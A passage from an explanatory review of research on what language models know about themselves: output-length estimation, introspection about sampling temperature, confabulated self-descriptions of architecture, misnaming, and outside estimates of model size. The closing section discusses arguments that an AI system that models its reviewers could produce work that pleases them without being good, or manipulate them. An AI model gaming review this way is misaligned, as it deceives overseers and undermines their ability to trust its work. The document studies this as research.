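| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | about 53,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | about 102,400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | about 53,200 |

The largest puzzle doesn't fit within Claude's limit by the paper's numbers, although the paper describes every puzzle as fitting within the limits of all the models. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking would have fewer than 7,000 tokens left for reasoning, if reasoning counts towards their limits as it does towards Claude's. Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

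The paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2 percent of the 12-disk puzzles, which would be impossible if each move took 25 tokens. Either that estimate is too high or the score is wrong (2 percent of 30 puzzles is less than one). The 10-disk puzzles are a fairer test of unfounded concern about running out of tokens, because their 1,023 moves need about 13,300 tokens, or 25,600 for Claude, and fit comfortably within the limit.

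The team repeated the experiment with shortest paths through grids. Accuracy was again lower when the worry appeared, but correct answers were shorter, the opposite of the Tower of Hanoi result. The loss of accuracy is therefore better supported than the loss of efficiency.

As a remedy, the team further trained GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that reached a correct solution without mentioning a lack of room. They trained on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested on puzzles with odd numbers. A control model trained on all the correct solutions, including those that mentioned a lack of room.

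| Disks | Correct before | Correct after | Correct after, control | Worry before | Worry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% | 28% | 12% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 63% | 34% |

The worry roughly halved. The gains in accuracy were small: out of 30 puzzles per size, the model solved two more with five disks and one more with seven. The control did much worse with five disks, which supports the team's case for removing the anxious examples. On 5×5 grids, which neither model had trained on, accuracy rose from 3.3 to 30.0 percent with the filtered examples and to 23.3 percent with the unfiltered ones, so most of that gain didn't depend on the filter.

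The training taught the model to keep working without commenting on the length of the answer. It may not have made the model better at estimating that length, and a model that never mentions length would also keep working on a puzzle whose solution really is too long to fit.

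## Estimating the length of the model's own output

Writing to a requested length, reporting the length of a finished text and holding an internal estimate of how much is still to come are separate abilities, and researchers have tested each of them. For example, a model asked for a 500-word essay might write 420 words and then report that it wrote 500, even if a probe of its activations could have predicted about 420 words before it began writing.

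### Writing to a requested length

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, gave 26 models 360 tasks in English and Chinese, such as answering questions, summarizing documents and writing stories. They combined each task with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese) and asked for exactly, at most or at least that length. For exact lengths, the score depends on the relative deviation d = (length written − length requested) / length requested:

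score = 100·e^(5d) if the text is too short, and 100·e^(−2d) if it is too long.

A text that is too short scores lower than one that is too long by the same amount, because users can cut extra text. A text 10 percent too short scores 61, one 10 percent too long scores 82, and one half the requested length scores 8.

Only three models averaged 60 or more on exact lengths. The table shows their scores and those of two other models at five of the ten lengths, with each model's average over all ten.

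| Model | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 | Average, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 58.5 | 74.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 25.9 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 16.5 | 1.6 | 49.1 |

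GPT-4o missed the 8,192-word target by 86 percent on average, writing roughly 1,150 words. This probably has more to do with how much the model will write than with how well it counts. At that length, models stopped early or refused in more than 10 percent of cases on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Longer inputs also lowered the scores of 21 of the 26 models when the team cut the same source texts to different lengths. One possible reason is that a model's position signals cover the prompt as well as the answer, so a model relying on them would have to subtract the prompt's length to know how much it had written.

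Reasoning lets a model draft a text and count its words before answering. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted, counted and revised texts with targets of 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words. This helped somewhat with short texts but failed with longer ones.

Reasoning raised Claude's scores by seven or eight points at 32 and 64 words, but by 10 to 12 points at 2,048 words and above, where counting a draft doesn't work. This suggests that counting wasn't the main benefit of reasoning. The model may have planned more material for the long texts. Reasoning didn't help every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 48.4, and its reasoning version averaged 44.0.

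### Reporting the length afterwards

*LIFEBENCH* also asked each model to end its text with a word count. In the paper's examples, models that wrote too much for a short target undercounted their words, and models that wrote too little for a long target overcounted them. Both errors bring the reported count closer to the requested one. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported counts that matched the request even when its text didn't. The paper concludes that this model assumes it has followed the instruction and doesn't measure the text.

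A fairer test of counting leaves the requested length out of the prompt. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 summaries of US government reports written by Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with target lengths of 100 to 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked only how many tokens it contained. The models were accurate on short texts, but in all three the error grew with the length of the summary. The same happened when the models counted words or sentences.

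Llama-3.1-8B was much better at counting words than tokens. When writing to length targets averaging 250, it missed word targets by 33 on average and token targets by 109. A model that could sense its own token positions should count tokens at least as well as words, since it reads text as tokens. Llama's results fit a model that learned about length from text written by people, who rarely count in tokens. Qwen3-8B did about equally badly with both kinds of target, missing by 61 words and 52 tokens.

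### Giving the model a counter

Xiao and colleagues then used software to pause the model at the end of each sentence, insert the number of tokens, words or sentences written so far, and let the model continue. The prompt explained what the numbers meant. The table shows how far the summaries were from the target length on average, without and with the counter. The targets ranged from 100 to 400 tokens or words, or from 5 to 30 sentences.

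| Model | Tokens | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.2 → 61.3 | 70.7 → 32.0 | 15.9 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 → 22.8 | 60.6 → 21.2 | 3.8 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 108.7 → 33.9 | 32.8 → 16.2 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

The counter at least halved the error in every case except Qwen3-4B with token targets, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The share of Qwen3-4B's summaries within 10 tokens of the target rose from 12 to 21 percent, so some of the others must have missed by more than before. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced this model's average error to 26.3 tokens.

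Even with an exact count, the model still has to end the text at the right point. If sentences have about 25 tokens and a writer always stops at the sentence end nearest the target, the average error is about six tokens. Qwen3-8B's error with the counter was almost four times that. The counter also lowered Qwen3-8B's quality score on general questions from 7.8 to 6.8 out of 10 when the target was in tokens. Further training on answers with inserted counts raised the score to 8.0 and cut the token error to 16.4, compared with 23.7 for the same training without counts.

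### What the activations hold before the first word

Before a model starts writing an answer, its activations may indicate how long the answer will be. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, recorded the activations of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and of their versions without post-training, just before the first word of each answer. They trained small probes on these activations to predict the number of tokens in the answer. For the chat models, the predictions followed the true lengths closely and remained strongly correlated with them on a different set of prompts. The correlations were weaker for the models without post-training.

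Besides predicting length, the probes did better than chance at predicting which animal a story would introduce and which option a model would choose in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning. Dong and colleagues call this response planning.

Prompts give strong hints about answer length, so a probe can predict length even if the model has no plan for the probe to read. For example, a request for a recipe usually gets a longer answer than a question about a capital city. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) compared such hints with the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They tried to predict, from the prompt alone, the length of each answer to GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

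| Basis for the prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The same number for every prompt (the median length) | 58.7 |
| The length and vocabulary of the prompt | 50.5 |
| A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |
| The median of nine other answers to the same prompt | 34.8 |

Simple features of the prompt's text account for half of the probe's improvement over the median. Some of the error is unavoidable because the model samples its words, so the same prompt produces answers of different lengths. No prediction made from the prompt alone could do much better than an error of 34.8 (last row).

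The activations before the first word therefore contain more information about the length than those simple features do, but this doesn't show that the model has privileged access to its own output length. A second language model that read the same prompt might predict the length just as well, and it would be a much stronger baseline than a list of word frequencies.

Diffusion language models make their early length estimates visible. Such a model starts with a rough version of the whole text and refines it in steps, rather than writing from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes how one such model answered a request to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first step, the wording was still uncertain, but the model already gave nearly 100 percent probability to padding, the filler after the end of an answer, at every position beyond 55. The finished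 answer had 50 tokens.

The expected length is the sum, over all positions, of the probability that the position does not hold padding. If the padding probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5 and then 1 for every later position, the expected length is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 tokens. The estimate stayed accurate when the researchers changed the number of sentences requested. This estimate comes from the model's output, while a researcher has to train a probe to get one from an ordinary language model.

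### Estimating what is left

Merzouk and colleagues also followed the estimate through the answer. If an answer has T tokens, the number remaining after token t is

r = T − t.

They trained a linear probe to predict r from the activations at every token. For comparison, they took the length predicted at the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token written. The paper illustrates the difference with an invented four-token answer, where the true remaining counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The countdown gives 9, 8, 7 and 6, so it is always off by 5. The probe gives 6, 3, 4 and 1, which is uneven but off by only 1 on average.

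The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on up to seven datasets. The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama on six of them.

| Dataset | Median | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
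| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Apart from the two counting datasets, its error was 52 to 89 percent of the median's. It also beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of the 20, so the activations often carry new information about length as the answer develops. The countdown was better by more than a token in five combinations.

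An error of 110 to 130 tokens is large, and the results depended partly on the dataset. Probes trained on one set of ordinary questions and tested on another dataset beat the median in 29 of 44 cases, but probes trained on the artificial counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. When the prompt fixes the length, a linear probe can use any activation that rises with the number in the prompt, even if that activation is unrelated to length in other tasks.

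The team also left out every answer that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens, including 31 percent of Llama's OpenThoughts test answers. The results therefore can't show whether a model's activations reveal that an answer is about to exceed its limit, the worry behind much of the behaviour called context anxiety.

### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they are about to reconsider an answer. If the activations hold an estimate of the remaining length, that estimate should rise at "Wait". Merzouk and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, because the larger models hardly ever wrote "Wait" on these questions. The word occurred 55 times in 1,287 answers. The probe's estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait", compared with a fall of 0.7 at matched tokens in other answers. The estimate rose at 95 percent of the occurrences.

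In one answer, chosen as an illustration, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 at "Wait", when the true number remaining was 802. The change was in the right direction, but both estimates were far too low. All 55 occurrences were in answers from the half where the probe did worst.

The jump also has a simpler explanation. In the probe's training data, "Wait" usually comes before a lot more text, so the probe may have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever the activations show that the current word is "Wait". A person reading the answer could make the same adjustment. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They could test it by comparing cases where the model continues at length after "Wait" with cases where it stops soon afterwards.

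### Changing the length by changing the activations

The team tested whether the probe's direction affects how much the model writes by adding it to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at every token while the model answered 1,319 GSM8K questions. At layer 24, subtracting the direction at a strength of 8 shortened the average answer from 227 to 155 tokens, and adding it at the same strength lengthened the answer to 283. Intermediate strengths produced average lengths between 155 and 283 tokens.

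This result comes from one model on one dataset. The team chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after trying three layers. At layer 8, adding the direction at a strength of 4 made answers shorter, and at layer 16 it made 67 percent of them reach the 1,024-token limit. The team didn't measure whether the answers remained correct. They also didn't add a random direction of the same size for comparison, so other disturbances might lengthen answers too.

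Even with that comparison, steering would show only that the model responds to an artificial change. To show that the model normally uses the estimate, researchers would have to remove the natural signal and see whether its answers then end in the wrong places. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku ran this kind of test on the model's character count.

### Why the stated estimate can still be wrong

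Dong and colleagues also asked their models to estimate the length of an answer in tokens before writing it. They compared these estimates with the true lengths using Spearman correlation, which measures only whether longer answers received higher estimates. The models without post-training scored close to zero, even with worked examples in the prompt. Most of the chat models did only slightly better, and far worse than the probes. The models' failure can't be explained by not knowing how many tokens make up a word, since a model that always gave the length in words would still rank the answers almost correctly.

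The probe had an advantage over the model because the researchers trained it on many pairs of activations and true lengths. For example, if one activation equals 0.01 times the number of tokens still to come, a trained probe can multiply a value of 1.5 by 100 and output 150. The model can use the same activation to determine when to finish without converting it into the word "150", since training on ordinary text rarely rewards that conversion. When someone asks how long the output will be, the model gives a number that is plausible in context, such as the length in the request.

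Alternatively, the model may have no single estimate of its output's length. Its activations may record what type of question it is answering, how many steps remain and whether the result has appeared yet. Each of these would help it choose the next word, and the probe would be combining them into a length that the model itself never computes. The poor transfer between some datasets fits this explanation, but the steering result gives some support to the view that the model has a single estimate.

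Training could connect the internal signal to a stated number by giving the model the true counts. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, did this for finished texts, using four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one part of the training, the model wrote to a requested length c and received the reward

max(0, 1 − |length written − c| / c).

A 400-word answer to a request for 500 words earned 0.8, and a 250-word answer to a request for 100 earned 0. In the other part, the team took the model's own answer, added a request to count its words, and trained the model to give the right number. Answers that badly missed their target length were still useful here, because software can count the words in any text. This part had the most weight at the start of training and none at the end.

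The trained models improved by about 21 points on average across three tests of length control. They scored 4.6 points higher than the best models trained with the length reward but without the counting exercise. Most of the gain was therefore possible without the counting exercise, so a model can learn to control the length of its output without learning to report it.

The exercise also teaches a model to measure text already in its context, which an outside reader could do too. To train it to state what its activations indicate about an answer's length before it writes the answer, a developer could ask for the estimate first and use the true count as the label. But once a model has written "about 200 tokens", it can make the estimate come true by stopping near 200. Dong and colleagues avoided this by comparing each estimate with the length of an answer from a separate run in which the model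 made no estimate.

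## What models say about their own architecture, size and settings

A model can make its estimate of an answer's length correct by stopping at the right point. It can't change its sampling temperature, number of layers or parameter count this way, so a statement about these is right or wrong whatever it writes next. Researchers need the true value to check such a statement, and temperature is the easiest to check because they set it themselves. Developers of open models publish layer and parameter counts, but outsiders don't have them for most commercial models.

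### Asking a model for its temperature

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its own sampling temperature, which can be set from 0 to 2. At the default setting of 1, the model usually answered that it had none, and it sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. They then told it that it had a sampling temperature and asked whether it was high or low. In their examples, the model correctly answered "low" at 0.5, but at 1.5 it rambled and never gave an accurate answer.

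A third prompt asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants, then use that sentence to judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", described this as simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan count these reports as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence led to the report.

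They chose representative examples and didn't measure how often the model was right. They also picked Gemini 1.0 because its output varied more with temperature than that of the newer Gemini 1.5, so temperature may have a weaker effect on the output of later models.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the definition is too broad. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly say whether he has a fever, but so can anyone else who looks at the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

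Their first experiment tested whether the reports follow the temperature or the style of the sentence. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for 567 replies per model.

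Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for unicorns or murlocs than for elephants. If the models could detect their temperature, they should instead have answered HIGH more often as the setting rose, whatever the prompt asked for.

The second experiment compared the models with outside judges, using only sentences written at temperatures of up to 0.5 or at least 1.5. In one condition, the model judged its own sentence in the same reply. In the other two, either the same model or a different one judged the sentence in a new conversation, where it also received a description of the prompt. Accuracy was no better than guessing, and the models judged their own sentences no more accurately than each other's.

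A model would get that score just by following the prompt's wording. There were six low settings (0 to 0.5) and six high ones (1.5 to 2), so a model that answers HIGH to every crazy sentence is right half the time.

The comparison with outside judges is weak evidence, because a single short sentence often contains little sign of its temperature, and a test that nobody can pass can't show whether models judge their own temperature better than outsiders do. The scores don't support the claim in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that the experiment shows an outside model can infer the temperature. The models also judged themselves at the temperature under test, where a high setting makes the choice between HIGH and LOW more random, while the separate judges ran at 0. This can't fully explain the results, because the same models also scored at chance when they judged at 0.

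Song and colleagues give good evidence that these four models couldn't reliably tell their own temperature, at least after one sentence. They didn't test whether a model could do so from a few hundred words of its own text, which would contain much stronger statistical evidence of the temperature.

### The wider dispute over privileged access

Most research on privileged access has asked whether models can predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model to answer questions such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be. They trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it, which they took as evidence of privileged access.

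Comșa and Shanahan note that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that the model could have worked out its reply internally and read the second character off it. An outsider can't easily do that, but it requires no knowledge of how the model produced the reply.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise another objection. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its predictions may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to it. To separate the two, they asked 21 open models about grammar. Take the pair "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model's own preference for the first sentence S₁ over the second sentence S₂ is

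ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated its stated preference from the probabilities of its possible answers.

Both methods gave mostly correct judgements of grammar, but they agreed with each other only weakly (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The team then compared each model's stated preferences with the probabilities of every other model. Some models differed only in the random numbers that training started from. In those pairs, a model's statements matched the other model's probabilities about as well as its own, so the team found no sign of privileged access.

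*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to reconcile the two results. A model may be better at predicting itself because it can use its own learned concepts, without any mechanism for observing its own processing.

Newer studies are still split. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on facts about their own and each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. But those other models all came from different families, so similarity could also account for this result.

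The largest comparison is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. Across nine sets of tests, they measured how often 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) did things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a policy. They then asked the models to predict these rates and compared their predictions with ones that didn't depend on self-knowledge. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern.

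| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes "capable AI agents in general", given only the situation | 0.16 |
| The model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what the other models say about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
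| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and it was worse than averaging the other models' answers. On one set of tests, self-knowledge could add almost nothing, because only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in question difficulty was specific to a model. But self-reports also did poorly on some tests of agents where most of the variation was specific to the model.

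The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that the models reported rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

A model could in principle simulate the behaviour these studies concern, but not its number of layers. If models mostly describe a typical AI assistant when asked about their behaviour, they should mostly describe a typical language model when asked about their architecture.

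### Detailed blueprints with no inside information

In *Another Blueprint in the Wall*, Khadangi (2026) asked six commercial models to describe the design limits they work under and the architecture they would prefer. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each tested in ten separate sessions. Khadangi set up an imaginary audience, pressed the model to be open, and asked for more technical detail in each of three steps. None of the steps gave the model new information about how its developer had built it.

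Most of the 60 sessions produced a similar design. The network refines a working memory in repeated passes, with more passes for harder questions. It has specialist sub-networks, a component that checks the result and another that decides when to stop. The model writes its answer only after the passes end. In one or two sessions per model, the design resembled an engineering document, with equations, diagrams and exact dimensions.

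| Model | Some details of its most elaborate design |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Width of 1,024; 128 memory slots; up to 32 rounds of processing |
| Claude Opus 5 | A six-layer core that the model runs repeatedly; about 10.6 billion stored parameters |
| Grok 4.6 | Width of 4,096; 48 blocks; 64 specialist sub-networks, of which 4 are active at a time |

Almost every component of these designs appears in published research. Universal Transformers (2019) run the same layer repeatedly, and Switch Transformers use specialist sub-networks. In all 20 sessions with the two Claude models, the design took in bytes or groups of bytes, much like the Byte Latent Transformer. In its documentation, Anthropic counts its models' input in tokens, so the models it sells probably don't work this way.

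Khadangi had no access to the internals of any of these models and doesn't claim that any of the designs are genuine. The question was mainly about a preferred architecture, so the designs can't be scored as right or wrong. They still show that a model can produce a complete and coherent specification without a source.

Confabulation is a fluent, specific answer produced without the information that would justify it. The term comes from medicine, where it describes patients with memory loss who fill the gaps with invented memories, without intending to deceive. In one example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a poem about elephants and a description of its creative process, and the description included reading the poem aloud several times. The model cannot do that, but people who write about their own poems often mention it.

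The same process would explain the blueprints. Published specifications are full of exact numbers, so a request for a full specification makes exact numbers likely as the next tokens. The model writes the kind of number that usually appears in those specifications, and no step compares it with the model's own network. Widths of 1,024 and 4,096, for example, are among the most common in published models.

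Some of the answers included good warnings. GPT-6 Astra wrote that it couldn't inspect its complete implementation, and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled its design a wishlist. But the warnings came at the start, before pages of detail, so a reader who sees only a screenshot of the diagram could take it for a leak. Some of Gemini's answers mixed the description of the current model with the plan for a better one.

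A model's description of its own architecture isn't more credible because the model repeats it across sessions. If the model draws on the same published papers each time, ten sessions will produce similar descriptions whether or not any of them resembles the real network. Agreement between models from different companies doesn't add credibility either, since they all learned from much the same research literature.

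The designs varied much more when Khadangi removed the imaginary audience but still asked for an architecture, even though the models' real architectures hadn't changed. This suggests that the framing helped produce the shared design, though the paper doesn't report the number of these control sessions or a measure of how similar the designs were.

### Which model is answering

A model's name should be the easiest fact about itself to get right, because its developer can teach it directly. An online survey asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", without a system prompt. Each question was asked five times in each of eight languages, giving 320 answers per model. To exclude services that add hidden instructions, the survey sent the word "hi" and checked how many tokens the service counted.

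About 60 percent of the models gave the wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1 percent of its answers. Over 320 questions, even a model that gives the wrong name 0.3 percent of the time would have about a 62 percent chance of doing so at least once. Across all models, about 8 percent of answers gave the wrong name, so a minority of models accounted for most of the errors.

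Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. When three versions of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100 percent of the time. Another model, which misnamed itself in 88 percent of its answers, used more than a dozen different wrong names.

A common explanation for wrong names is that developers train their models on text generated by another company's model, including passages where that model introduces itself. This fits Kimi's consistent answers, though it doesn't prove how Moonshot trained it. It fits less well with Claude Opus 4.8, which gave wrong names only when the question was in Chinese. A more likely cause there is that Chinese-speaking assistants in the training text are often Chinese models. A model trained without any documents about language models would have neither source of wrong names.

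The survey also included leading questions such as "Are you Qwen?", which only suggested names from outside the model's own family. Models accepted Qwen more often than any other suggested name, and hardly any accepted Llama or Mistral. Some models will agree to a false name if the question suggests it, which is another reason to be careful with a single answer.

*Who Am I?* (Wei, 2026), a self-published, exploratory paper, reports a much smaller test of five models running on a local computer. The software records which model is loaded, so their answers can be checked. One model alternated between calling itself Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen in the same conversation. Two Qwen models named their family correctly but said they didn't know their exact version. A model loaded as "ornith-1.5:35b" insisted that it was Claude and confabulated an account of how it ran on Anthropic's servers.

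### Where correct answers come from

A model gives its name correctly when someone has supplied it, in post-training or in the system prompt. Both methods work just as well for a false name. If a company builds a service on an open model and writes "You are Nova" in the system prompt, the model will usually say that it is Nova. That is the correct name of the product, but it doesn't identify the weights that produced the answer. Wei therefore distinguishes the model's family, its version, the file the software has loaded and the name in the system prompt, and recommends taking the model's identity from the software.

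The initial training data is a poorer source because developers collect most of it before they finish the model and publish its details. It therefore describes earlier models, and a model that relies on it may give its predecessor's version number.

The same sources determine whether a model can state its size and limits. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026), a study of database queries, lists what developers had documented about the models it used as of October 2026. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's documentation gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens but no architecture or parameter count. A developer or user could therefore put the window size in the prompt for GPT-5.5 to repeat, but there is no public parameter count for it to repeat.

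Open models often have their size in their names, so a prompt that includes the name also includes the answer. The figure may be approximate. For example, the "120B" in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a rounded parameter count.

A search found no published study that asks many models for their parameter counts or context windows and checks the answers. Wei's test covers only names and versions. A larger test could use open models, whose sizes are public, and ask each one without a system prompt. Scoring the ratio of the stated size to the true size would make sense, because sizes range from under a billion parameters to more than a trillion. A model with 8 billion parameters that answers "70 billion" would be wrong by a factor of 8.75.

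Such a test would also need baselines. One is to give the same answer for every model, such as 175 billion parameters, the widely published size of GPT-3. Another is to tell a second model the first model's name and ask for the first model's size. If the second model does as well, the answer is public knowledge, and the first model needed to know only its own name.

### Estimating a closed model's size from what it knows

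Outsiders have tried to estimate the size of commercial models. One method uses a service's price and speed, along with assumptions about the hardware, and its estimates can be off by more than a factor of two. Li instead uses how well a model recalls obscure facts.

The test has 1,400 questions on facts such as the year an institution opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted them into seven levels of obscurity according to which of six reference models could answer them. The reference models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to a leading commercial model. He tested 93 open models of known size and fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of the parameter count. On that line, accuracy rises by about 15.9 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size.

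The line turns a difference in accuracy into a ratio of sizes. If two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters score A₁ and A₂, then

N₁ / N₂ = 10^((A₁ − A₂) / 0.159).

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1 percent. If accuracy rises 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, the 11.5-point difference implies that GPT-5.5 has about 5.3 times as many parameters as Opus 4.5. Li estimates that Opus 4.5 has about 892 billion, which would give GPT-5.5 about 4.7 trillion, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

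By the same formula, five extra percentage points of accuracy double the estimated size. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. But he estimated about 490 billion parameters for a Nemotron model that has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

A model that declines to answer also looks smaller than it is. Without reasoning, the estimates for four successive versions of Claude Opus, 4.5 to 4.8, were about 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the decline to the later versions refusing more questions, and treats these estimates as lower bounds. A change in post-training can therefore look like a change in size.

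The first version of the paper, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and that number circulated widely online. The blog post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* reproduced the work and found two faults. About 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, for example because two researchers shared a name. The scoring also took points off for wrong answers but raised any negative score for a level to zero, although the paper claimed that negative scores were not raised.

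If a small model gets 10 of a level's 200 questions right and 60 wrong, and declines the rest, a full-point penalty for each wrong answer gives it a score of (10 − 60) / 200, or −25 percent, which the rule raises to zero. Small models guess wrongly more often, so the rule raised their scores most and flattened the line. On a flatter line, the same lead in accuracy implies a much larger lead in size. After correcting both faults, the post put GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters, though its writers said they didn't trust that number either.

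In a reply, Li recalculated the estimate under several scoring rules, all fitted to 89 open models.

| Points off for a wrong answer | Negative level scores | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot occur | 7.6 trillion |
| Half a point | Raised to zero | 8.3 trillion |
| Half a point | Kept | 3.1 trillion |
| One point | Raised to zero | 8.8 trillion |
| One point | Kept | 1.9 trillion |

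Li conceded that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He said he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. The revised version drops the penalty, removes 89 faulty questions and reports ranges, and these changes brought its estimate for GPT-5.5 to 4.7 trillion. Its estimates above a trillion still depend on only two open models of that size.

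The critics did confirm that larger models tend to know more rare facts, and the method can tell a model with 10 billion parameters from one with a trillion. Like any test of behaviour, it can't recover an exact count, because networks of different sizes can behave identically.

Models can also learn published estimates of their size from training data. If the 9.7 trillion figure enters the training data of a later GPT model, that model may give it when asked about its size. The answer would be specific, and a user could find a source that gives the same figure, but the model would only be repeating an outsider's calculation that its own author has since revised.

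## Models trained without documents about language models

A language model can't repeat a published estimate of its size if that estimate was never in its training data. Developers choose the data, so they could leave out the papers, manuals and forum posts that explain how language models work. The arguments for doing this are mostly about what a model could do if it understood the people who check its work and the tests it has to pass, rather than about layers or tokens.

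### Reasons for keeping a model ignorant

Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for more research on AI systems that don't model people. Their example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. Engineers first run it on invented cities and review the designs. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may produce designs that please the reviewers without being good. If it knows only about transport, the reviewers' approval is better evidence that a design is good.

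Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and every good design looks good to the reviewers. If 10 percent of the bad designs also look good, the probability that a design that passes review is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91 percent. If the system has learned to please reviewers, so that 80 percent of its bad designs look good, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56 percent.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a faulty system with a good psychological model of people could use it to manipulate them. They admit that it is difficult to build useful systems without such models. Designing transport for people already involves information about people, and it isn't clear how to specify useful tasks for a system that knows nothing about what people want.

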